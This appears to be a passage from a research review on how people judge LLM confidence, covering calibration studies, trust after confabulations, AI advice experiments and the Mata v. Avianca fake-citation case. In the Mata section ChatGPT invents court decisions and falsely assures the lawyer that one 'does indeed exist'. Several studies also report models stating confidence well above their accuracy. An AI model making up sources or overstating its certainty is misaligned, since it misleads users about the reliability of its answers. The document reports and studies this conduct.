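The 301 readers were recruited online, and each judged 40 answers. For each answer, they saw the question and the model's explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They never saw the model's own probability. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity" and added a paragraph about momentum. In the first experiment, 122 of the readers saw the explanations that the models wrote by default.

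Steyvers and colleagues then calculated two figures for the models and for the readers: expected calibration error, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and AUC, the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one. The differences between model and reader are the two gaps:

calibration gap = readers' calibration error − model's calibration error

discrimination gap = model's AUC − readers' AUC

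The last column of the table comes from the second experiment, in which the wording of the explanations varied.

| | Model | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o-mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
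| AUC, PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUC, GPT-4o-mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, GPT-3.5 had a calibration gap of 0.160 and a discrimination gap of 0.162. GPT-4o-mini had a calibration gap of only 0.024 but the largest discrimination gap, 0.188. Calibration alone would suggest that readers' confidence in GPT-4o-mini's answers was almost as accurate as the model's own, but readers had little idea which answers were false.

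The discrimination gap is also the more robust result. The researchers chose questions to cover all levels of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o-mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the ones that readers saw. A reader who expected its normal performance would look overconfident because of how the questions were chosen. That expectation can't explain the poor AUC, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

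Readers who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at this. For GPT-3.5's answers, their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for people who rated their own knowledge lower.

### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations in nine versions, one for each combination of three levels of certainty and three lengths. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. The briefest versions gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

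Readers were more confident that an answer was right when its explanation was longer. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues infer that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue.

The paper offers two guesses about why models explain doubtful answers so confidently. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that once a model has given an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. The experiment's prompts would have encouraged this second effect, since they included the model's answer and an instruction to explain why it gave that answer.

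### Wording that matches the model's confidence

For all three models, readers had the least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", more in those that began "I am somewhat sure" and the most in those that began "I am sure".

This suggested matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, which the team tested by simulation. Different people had seen the same question with different wordings, so the researchers could keep only the ratings in which the wording fitted the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above that.

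Both gaps narrowed for every model. For GPT-3.5, the calibration gap fell from 0.160 to 0.046 and the discrimination gap from 0.162 to 0.057. Readers of GPT-4o-mini ended up better calibrated than the model, which had been somewhat underconfident.

These figures are probably slightly too favorable, because the team picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5 had an AUC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203, both still better than with default explanations. Each participant also saw "I am sure" attached to answers regardless of the model's confidence, so nobody used a system with matched wording. People who did might learn to pay more attention to the wording.

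Instructing a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its answer. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a very short, doubtful explanation of the cart question, it wrote that it was not sure about velocity, then concluded, "The correct answer is [D]." Option D, linear momentum, was wrong.

Matching the model's wording to its confidence helped readers judge whether its answers were right, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, readers gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a good one. Outside the experiment, they could have looked up the answer or suspended judgment, so being better able to judge the model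 may help them more there.

### Asking newer models how sure they are

Companies often don't give access to a model's internal probabilities, but anyone can ask a model how sure it is. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 how sure they were of their answers. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%.

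One of the six sets, LifeEval, is new. It gives a model an American's sex and current age and asks it to predict their age at death. The model also has to state the chance that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the real chance for any prediction, so the researchers could compare it directly with the model's stated chance. They could also make the task harder or easier, without changing the subject, by narrowing or widening the margin.

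Five of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The other six were ordinary chat models.

| Model | Type | Average confidence | Average real chance | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 54.5% | −1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 54.0% | −4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | +2.8 |
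| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | −0.4 |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 54.2% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | +5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 53.8% | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 53.3% | +10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 48.4% | +11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 53.5% | +18.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | +26.8 |

The chat models were overconfident by about 14 points on average, while the reasoning models' confidence was almost exactly right. The two groups made equally good predictions, apart from the smallest Llama model, so they differed mainly in how accurate their confidence was.

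Averages can hide errors in opposite directions. With a one-year margin, the models were overconfident: their average confidence was 34.2%, but their real chance of being right was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, they were underconfident, at 80.5% against 92.0%. Psychologists have long observed this "hard-easy effect" in people, whose confidence also changes less than it should when a task gets harder. In the most extreme case, Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence barely changed, so its overconfidence grew by almost a full point for every point of added difficulty.

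Some models had probably memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from GPT-o3. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed almost no signs of it and were still within about four points of the truth, so memorisation doesn't fully explain the models' accuracy.

LifeEval may still be an easy test of self-knowledge. Nobody can predict a stranger's death to the year, and a model can use general statistics to work out how uncertain it should be. But to flag a confabulation, it has to detect that a particular statement of its own is false. Another of the six sets comes closer to testing that. In it, models were shown answers, told the answers were their own, and asked how likely each was to be right. 52% of the answers were right. GPT-o3's average confidence was 54%, but Claude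 Sonnet 4, which had been slightly too cautious about lifespans, averaged 96%. Good calibration on one kind of question therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on another.

### Later models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Some of their 200 questions have answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. They scored the models with a formula that weather forecasters also use, the Brier score:

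Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores about 0.90 at 95% confidence but only 0.06 at 25%. Someone who guesses at random among four options and honestly reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, even though it was one of the newest models tested. It got 55% of the questions right but would have scored better if it had said it was guessing every time.

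The Brier score depends on knowledge as well as calibration. The human volunteer had the lowest expected calibration error (0.053), and GPT-5 at its standard setting had a slightly lower error than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.067 against 0.069). With 200 questions, differences this small are weak evidence that one is better calibrated than another.

It is hard to say how well calibrated the leading models of late 2026 are. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) surveyed developers' reports on recent leading models and found that none gave calibration results, though they covered dozens of benchmarks. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did include calibration results.

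### Confidence labels on logic puzzles

An AI system can show its confidence as a score, separate from the wording of its explanation. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how people use such scores by giving 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer.

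The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten of the twenty puzzles. On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the answer: high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. On seven, the label was reversed. The remaining five had a medium label.

| | Label fitted the answer | Label misled |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after advice | +20 points | +2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |

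Fregosi and colleagues defined appropriate reliance as the share of cases in which people made good use of the advice. They counted a case if the person was right despite wrong advice or switched from a wrong answer to a right one. When the person and the AI had agreed from the start, the case counted if the person became surer of a right answer or less sure of a wrong one. This makes the measure broader than the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues.

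Misleading confidence labels did harm whether they were too high or too low. People who started with the right answer were more likely to give it up when the AI's wrong answer was labeled high confidence than when it was labeled low. People who started with a wrong answer kept it far more often than they switched when the AI's right answer was labeled low confidence, but they switched more often than they kept it when the label was high. Labels that were too low probably did more harm in this experiment because the puzzles were hard. In a pilot, people working alone solved only about 26% of them, so most participants had a wrong answer to correct rather than a right one to lose.

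The paper calls the two conditions "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but calibration can only be judged over many answers. One dry day doesn't make a forecaster who gave a 90% chance of rain miscalibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated model would sometimes be wrong with high confidence, whereas in this experiment the fitting labels always matched whether the answer was correct, and the misleading labels never did. The 18-point difference in accuracy therefore compares two extremes, and a real confidence score would fall between them. The two conditions also used different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so the puzzles could explain some of the difference.

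Participants rated how useful each piece of advice was on a four-point scale. Advice with high confidence averaged 2.48 and advice with low confidence 1.87, a difference of 0.61. Advice whose confidence label fitted the answer averaged 2.21 and advice whose label did not averaged 2.09, a difference of only 0.12. If ordinary users react the same way, a company that trains its models on user ratings has more to gain from making the models sound sure than from making their confidence accurate.

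### Explanations and pauses timed to trust

People may also disregard a good confidence score because they already trust the AI too much or too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tried to correct for this by changing what people saw based on how much they trusted the AI at that moment.

The researchers used two tasks. People with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed fictional patients from a list of symptoms, with four options. Each person worked through 30 problems. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, gave a final answer, and were told which was correct. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set its accuracy. For the science questions, they made a well-calibrated AI that was right 71% of the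 time and an overconfident one that was right 64% of the time. The doctors had only a calibrated AI.

Trust affected what doctors did with the AI's next piece of advice. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

In the main experiments, after a trust rating below 5, the next piece of advice came with a supporting explanation of three or four sentences in favour of the AI's answer. A rating above 8 led to a counter-explanation of why the answer might be wrong. For one patient, a seven-year-old with a fever, a recent cold and a hoarse voice, the supporting explanation was that hoarseness after a cold points to acute laryngitis. The counter-explanation was that pain around the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis.

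The table gives the range of improvements over people who got no explanations, across the two science settings and the doctors.

| | Supporting explanations, when trust was low | Counter-explanations, when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | 13–31% less underreliance | 10–23% less overreliance |
| Underreliance and overreliance added together | 9–38% less | 19–36% less |
| Final accuracy | 10–19% better | 8–20% better |

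The paper's headline figure, "up to 38%" less inappropriate reliance, is the top of the range in the second row and applies only when trust was low and the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The paper measures inappropriate reliance by adding the underreliance and overreliance rates, so someone who rejects 50% of right advice and accepts 30% of wrong advice scores 80%. It does not specify whether the 38% is a relative reduction or a number of percentage points. A relative reduction would lower a score of 80% to about 50%, while a drop of 38 percentage points would lower it to 42%.

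When people got a supporting explanation at every disagreement, the benefits were smaller or disappeared, and doctors became less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people saw so many misleading explanations that they stopped trusting any.

The researchers also tried slowing people down, using the science questions and the calibrated AI. When trust was high, people had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before giving their own, which reduced overreliance. When trust was low, a message saying that the AI was thinking appeared for ten seconds before its answer. The AI did no extra thinking in that time, and the message did not help.

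Each condition had only 20 or 30 people. The comparisons at low or high trust are also less secure than those in a simple randomized experiment, because the explanations themselves could affect whose trust rose or fell. A real chatbot would have to estimate how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of earlier problems, and the best estimates correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.51). Most users also don't learn the right answer after each question, so their trust would develop differently.

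### When the model is confidently wrong

All of these remedies depend on the model's confidence tracking whether its answer is correct. GPT-3.5's AUC of 0.751 means that when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong answer had higher confidence about a quarter of the time. If a model gives 95% to a false birthday, the matching rule will make it write "I am sure", and the reader will be worse off than with no rule. In Fregosi and colleagues' puzzles, a high confidence label on a wrong answer did this kind of damage.

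Timing an explanation to the user's trust doesn't remove the problem, because how much a user trusts the model doesn't indicate whether its next answer is false. In *Adjust for Trust*, GPT-4o wrote the supporting explanations and made a convincing case for every option, including the wrong ones. People had to decide whether to accept an explanation based on its content, the confidence score and their own knowledge. A pause gives them more time to decide but no new information.

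In a further test, Srinivasan and Thomason used a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which answered each science question ten times. The most common answer became its advice, and the share of attempts that agreed became its confidence. For a counter-explanation, they used the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer. This worked fairly well overall. At moments of low or high trust, people's accuracy on disagreements was 67.8%, compared with 58.4% for a group without explanations. But if all ten attempts gave the same false answer, the displayed confidence would be 100% and there would be no counter-explanation. Kelly and colleagues found many such repeated errors in their tests.

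On some tasks, a model's stated confidence is no guide to whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on one narrow task, judging an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when it was wrong. Average confidence also differed widely between models, so a high number mostly reflected which model had produced it.

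An AI's reported confidence can also be unhelpful when people most need it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had 23 expert quiz players compete alongside 16 AI agents in 24 matches. The human-AI teams did better than people or AI alone. But when a player and an AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence was close to useless for deciding which was right.

A model's confidence scores can separate right answers from wrong ones well overall but fail to do so when the user disagrees with the model. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. The user agrees with it on 60 easy ones, and it gets all of them right, reporting 95% confidence each time. The user disagrees on the other 40, and the model gets half of them right but reports 70% confidence every time. The AUC of its confidence scores is 0.875 over all 100 questions, higher than for any model in Steyvers and colleagues'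 study, but only 0.5 on the 40 disagreements. A user who looks at the score only when the model contradicts them can't use it to tell which of those answers are right.

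## What users do after they notice a false answer

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people online between 6 December 2024 and 8 January 2025 about how false answers from ChatGPT had affected their trust in it. Most lived in Germany (65%) or Switzerland (29%). Five had never used a language model. Of the other 187, 68% had noticed a confabulation themselves, 18% said they had not, and 14% weren't sure.

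About half of these users (49%) said their trust had not changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly, and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Ryser and colleagues conclude that users recalibrate their trust after noticing a false answer, depending on their earlier experiences and how much the task matters. Their survey is good evidence that reactions vary widely, but much weaker evidence that anyone's trust became more accurate.

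Even the 49% is hard to interpret. If all 187 users answered the question, about 60 of them had never noticed a confabulation and may have had no reason to change their minds. Among the roughly 127 who had, the share whose trust fell could be from 28% to 75%, depending on how the other 60 answered.

Users also differed in what they did next. One had gone back to "normal 'googling'". Another had become a bit suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. One in five wanted it to cite its sources consistently, which would help mainly those who open them. Ryser and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted answers with references, even made-up ones, until they checked the references.

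### Trust that depends on the stakes

About 11% of users said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported 70–80% trust when an answer had to be correct.

Taken literally, this user's percentages are miscalibrated, because ChatGPT doesn't become less accurate when an answer matters more. If it is right 75% of the time on some kind of history question, 75% is the right level of trust for both a pub quiz and a university essay. Higher stakes do make more checking worthwhile, so the user was sensible to check answers for university essays.

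Higher-stakes questions may sometimes also be the ones ChatGPT answers less reliably. Another user would never trust ChatGPT with "important and complex questions" outside their own knowledge, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. If ChatGPT makes more mistakes on complex questions, this user's reliance partly matches its accuracy. But Kelly and colleagues found that models often fail at things people find easy, so an everyday question is not necessarily safe.

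When asked whether they verified ChatGPT's answers, 38% of users said always, 51% said sometimes and 11% said never. These rates of checking are surprisingly high compared with a survey by the consultancy EY, cited by Ryser and colleagues, in which only 27% of users in Germany verified AI-generated content. The questions may have differed, or the ChatGPT survey may have attracted unusually careful people, but some respondents probably overstated how much they check. A few said that they always verified ChatGPT's output and also that they accepted its summaries uncritically.

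### Gut feeling

Some users relied on intuition to decide what to check. One wrote, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct." Ryser and colleagues propose adding intuition to the list of factors that shape trust in language models. They recommend using it to look for implausible or inconsistent answers, especially when people can't verify an answer any other way.

This is reasonable advice for someone who would otherwise check nothing, but intuition catches only the false answers that look odd. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are false and four of those look strange. A reader who checks only strange answers will catch the four and accept the other six. The reader may also overrate this method, because their intuition flagged every false answer they know about. Ryser and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's warning that quick judgments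 can produce an "illusion of validity".

### Whether trust became calibrated

Ryser and colleagues could not test whether users' trust became calibrated. That would require comparing each person's trust with ChatGPT's accuracy on the tasks they use it for, and the study had only the users' own accounts, collected once. The researchers recruited people through their university's channels, LinkedIn and email, and 82% of the users already knew that language models confabulate. The researchers suggest that the size and variety of the sample make it representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds, but even a large sample recruited this way can leave out people who know or care little about the subject.

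The survey itself also lowered some people's trust. It included an example of a confabulation, and at least two of the people who reported a large loss of trust had apparently not known about the problem before seeing the example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This is close to the blanket mistrust that, according to the paper, confabulations do not cause, although the feeling may not have lasted beyond the survey.

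After noticing a false answer, users can lower their trust to a level that is more accurate on average but still wrong for particular tasks. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time about grammar and 50% of the time about citations, and a user expects 90% for both. After catching a false citation, the user expects 70% for both. This is close to the chatbot's average accuracy of 72.5% across the two tasks, but the user now underestimates its accuracy on grammar by 25 percentage points and still overestimates its accuracy on citations by 20.

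### Betting on a system that has been wrong

An older experiment gives better evidence of how people behave after false answers, because it had them bet money. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people played 60 rounds of a game. In each round, the player saw a question, an AI's answer and the AI's confidence as a percentage. The player decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the truth. The questions were about invented facts, such as which painting someone discovered in a hidden vault in 2020, so players couldn't know the answers or look them up.

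The team simulated the AI, so the results don't depend on how good the models of 2023 were. It was normally right 70% of the time. Its answers were always right when its confidence score was above 55% and always wrong when the score was below 45%.

For one group of players, the AI gave five wrong answers in rounds 11 to 15, each with at least 70% confidence. It then went back to normal for the other 45 rounds. These players' bets fell by about 1.4 cents from their earlier level, and they were still betting less than other players at the end of the game.

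Another group instead saw five right answers given with very low confidence. Their bets fell less than those of the players who had seen confident errors, but they earned almost as little afterward, 4.2 cents per round compared with 4.0. Players who had seen neither earned 5.2 cents.

The team also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet, rounds 41–60 | Correct decisions, rounds 41–60 | Earnings from round 19 on |
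|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

The fall in bets after a single error could easily be due to chance. One confident mistake may therefore do little lasting damage to users' trust, while several in a row do a lot.

By the last 20 rounds, players who had seen five errors judged the answers almost as well as players who had seen none (90% against 92%), but they bet 1.5 cents less per round. They had apparently relearned how to read the confidence scores but were still less willing to act on them. Their caution cost them money in this game, but it was reasonable, because a third of the first 15 answers had been confidently wrong and nobody had told them that the fault was over.

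Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the size of a player's bet as a measure of trust in the AI. More precisely, it measures trust in the player's own verdict, because players could also bet that the AI was wrong. A small bet means the player isn't sure how reliable the confidence score is.

In another experiment, the AI answered trivia and mathematics questions but made confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. Players did distinguish between the subjects, but the drop was more than half as large where the AI had been working normally, much as the user who caught a false citation came to doubt the grammar advice.

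The game lasted less than seven minutes on average, so "slow recovery" means slow over a few dozen questions. The researchers suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction. Players also learned the truth after every round, which gave them a much better chance to rebuild trust than most chatbot users get.

### Early errors in augmented reality

In the betting game, losing trust hurt participants' results because the AI had gone back to normal. Distrust is more useful when a system is still making mistakes. Rejc (2026), in the University of Vienna master's thesis *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, studied people who were guided by a language model through tasks on a juice-mixing machine. They worked with augmented reality, which adds digital information to the user's view of real objects.

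In the first study, 18 people received highly accurate guidance, and their trust stayed moderate and stable. A second study, also with 18 people, introduced errors into the guidance. Trust fell after the early errors, then levelled off, and was significantly lower than in the first study. People with higher trust followed more of the wrong guidance and did worse at the tasks. Eye tracking indicated that they also checked less.

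These results fit the idea that early errors determine how much people trust what follows, but a proper test would require giving some people the same errors later. The link between trust and overreliance is also a correlation among very few people. Those who trusted the guidance more may have differed in other ways, such as how well they understood the machine.

### Distrust and investment advice

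Many people distrust AI, whether or not they have caught it in a mistake. *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"; Antipov, 2026) describes three experiments, with more than 1,250 participants, in which the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes tested whether such people resist AI advice. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then decided how much to invest, with real money at stake, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount.

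In all three experiments, the AI's advice influenced people about as much as human advice did. In the one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less.

Musso and Kappes (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, explain how they measured influence in two earlier experiments of this design, which may be among the three. They used a standard figure called the weight of advice:

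weight of advice = (final amount − first amount) ÷ (advised amount − first amount)

If someone plans to invest £20, hears a recommendation of £60 and invests £40, the weight is the £20 change divided by the £40 gap between the plan and the recommendation, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.43, so a typical participant in this example would have invested about £37.

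The weight of advice measures an actual change of mind because it starts from a person's first decision. It doesn't account for the quality of the advice, so someone who moves 43% of the way towards a terrible investment gets the same score as someone who moves 43% towards an excellent one. According to Antipov, the psychologists did not test how accurate or profitable the AI's recommendations were. Their results are therefore evidence that the AI influenced people's decisions, but they don't show whether people relied on it too much.

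The earlier experiments also make the contrast between attitude and behaviour look smaller. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefers an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefers a human), participants in the first experiment averaged about 57, close to indifference. Those with strong preferences gave more weight to the adviser they preferred, so we can't conclude that even people who hate AI follow it as readily as they follow a person.

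People can mildly prefer human advisers and still be influenced equally by advice from an AI. Preferring a human adviser means comparing two sources, but participants received advice from only one and had to decide whether it seemed sensible. Musso and Kappes suggest that people can dislike AI for reasons that hardly affect how they judge a particular recommendation. A false answer, however, is direct evidence about the system's advice, which may be why errors changed behaviour in the betting game while general distrust did not here.

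### When the advice is bad

Another investment experiment did control the quality of the advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one.

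The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest, even though this gave people a reason to be suspicious of this chatbot in particular. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund were significantly less effective.

AI advice is not always as persuasive as human advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, which found a strong "human superiority effect". It separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it, which matters here because only the second group acts on its trust. Musso and Kappes's finding that AI and human advice had equal influence may not extend far beyond investment games.

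High trust doesn't guarantee influence. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. Since human advice had no detectable effect either, people may have already decided what to give. Advice could also have raised some donations and lowered others without changing the average.

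### Rejecting an answer and still doubting

People who reject an AI's advice may still become less confident in their own judgment. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 440-person experiment in which people were less confident in their judgments when advice labelled as coming from AI disagreed with them. The drop was larger among those who rejected the advice.

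This may be because people who keep their own answer still face an objection they may not be able to refute, whereas switching to the AI's answer would have ended the disagreement. Schemmer and colleagues' measure of self-reliance would count keeping a correct answer against false advice as a success, even if the person is now less sure of it and more likely to give way next time.

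## Invented citations in court

In 2023, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz relied in court on a decision that ChatGPT had described, even though he had searched for it and couldn't find it. His case, *Mata v. Avianca*, became the first widely publicised one in which a lawyer cited decisions that a chatbot had made up. By October 2026, a public database of similar cases had more than 2,000 entries.

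Lawyers cite earlier decisions, called precedents, to show a judge how courts have applied the law. A citation gives the location of the published decision. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 in volume 925 of the third series of the Federal Reporter, which publishes decisions of US appeals courts. Looking up a citation usually takes a few minutes, so an invented decision should be one of the easiest confabulations to catch.

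### What Schwartz asked ChatGPT

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period for filing the claim.

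The lawyer had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal decisions. He had heard about ChatGPT from press reports and relatives, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) quotes the lawyer's requests to ChatGPT.

Schwartz began by telling ChatGPT to "argue that" the bankruptcy had paused the deadline. ChatGPT described the relevant law in general terms and agreed with him, but cited no cases. He then asked it to "provide case law in support", and later to "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". It supplied summaries and extracts of decisions, at least six of which did not exist. His requests were all worded as if supporting cases existed, much as Allan Brooks's first questions about his theory invited agreement.

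### How he tried to confirm the cases

Schwartz found two of the cases ChatGPT gave him in Fastcase. He also searched for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the cases ChatGPT had invented, and found nothing. He told the court he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access: "I just never thought it could be made up."

His search had given him the right answer, but he misread the result because he misunderstood ChatGPT. A search engine points to documents that exist, so if one of its results is missing from another database, that database is probably incomplete. But a language model can make up cases, and it probably has if a case it supplied is missing from the database.

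Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. In May 2023, he told the court that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable. In June, he said he had already suspected the case was fake when he asked, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel counted these conflicting accounts against him.

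### What the lawyers filed

Schwartz wrote the court document, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it, because Schwartz could not practise in that federal court. LoDuca read it for "flow" and grammar and looked up none of the cases. They filed it on 1 March 2023, and had several chances to correct it:

- On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it.
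- On 11 and 12 April, Castel, who had searched for the cases himself, ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions.
- On 25 April, after LoDuca had won extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, they filed copies or extracts of eight. Six were ChatGPT's inventions, but the lawyers did not mention ChatGPT.
- On 25 May, after Castel had threatened sanctions, they admitted for the first time where the cases came from.

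### The ruling and the duty to check

Castel saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool. But under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that the law supports its arguments. A lawyer can also break the rule by continuing to defend a filed document after learning that it is wrong. New York's professional rules forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law or failing to correct one.

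Castel had raised sanctions himself, without a request from Avianca, so he had to find that the lawyers acted in bad faith; careless research was not enough. He decided that Schwartz knew *Varghese* probably did not exist and had consciously avoided confirming this. LoDuca had sworn to the truth of the April filing with no basis for doing so.

The two lawyers and their firm had to pay a joint penalty of $5,000 and write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of a decision. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted the problem after Avianca's reply or his April orders. Schwartz's original mistake came largely from not knowing what ChatGPT was, but he kept relying on the cases after he had good evidence that they were fake.

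### The Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of such cases. It had 206 entries in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025). The legal AI vendor Vaquill AI reports that it had 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them from the United States. The list grew by about five cases a day between those last two dates, though some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin had only just found.

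Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is normally not enough, but at his discretion he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He does not try to track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court documents.

The database records whether the person who used the AI was a lawyer or a self-represented litigant. It lists four other cases from the ten weeks before the *Mata* ruling, three of which involved people representing themselves. In one of those three, an Australian court said only that a man might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT. The fourth case involved a Brazilian lawyer who had filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT, so not all the early entries concern false citations.

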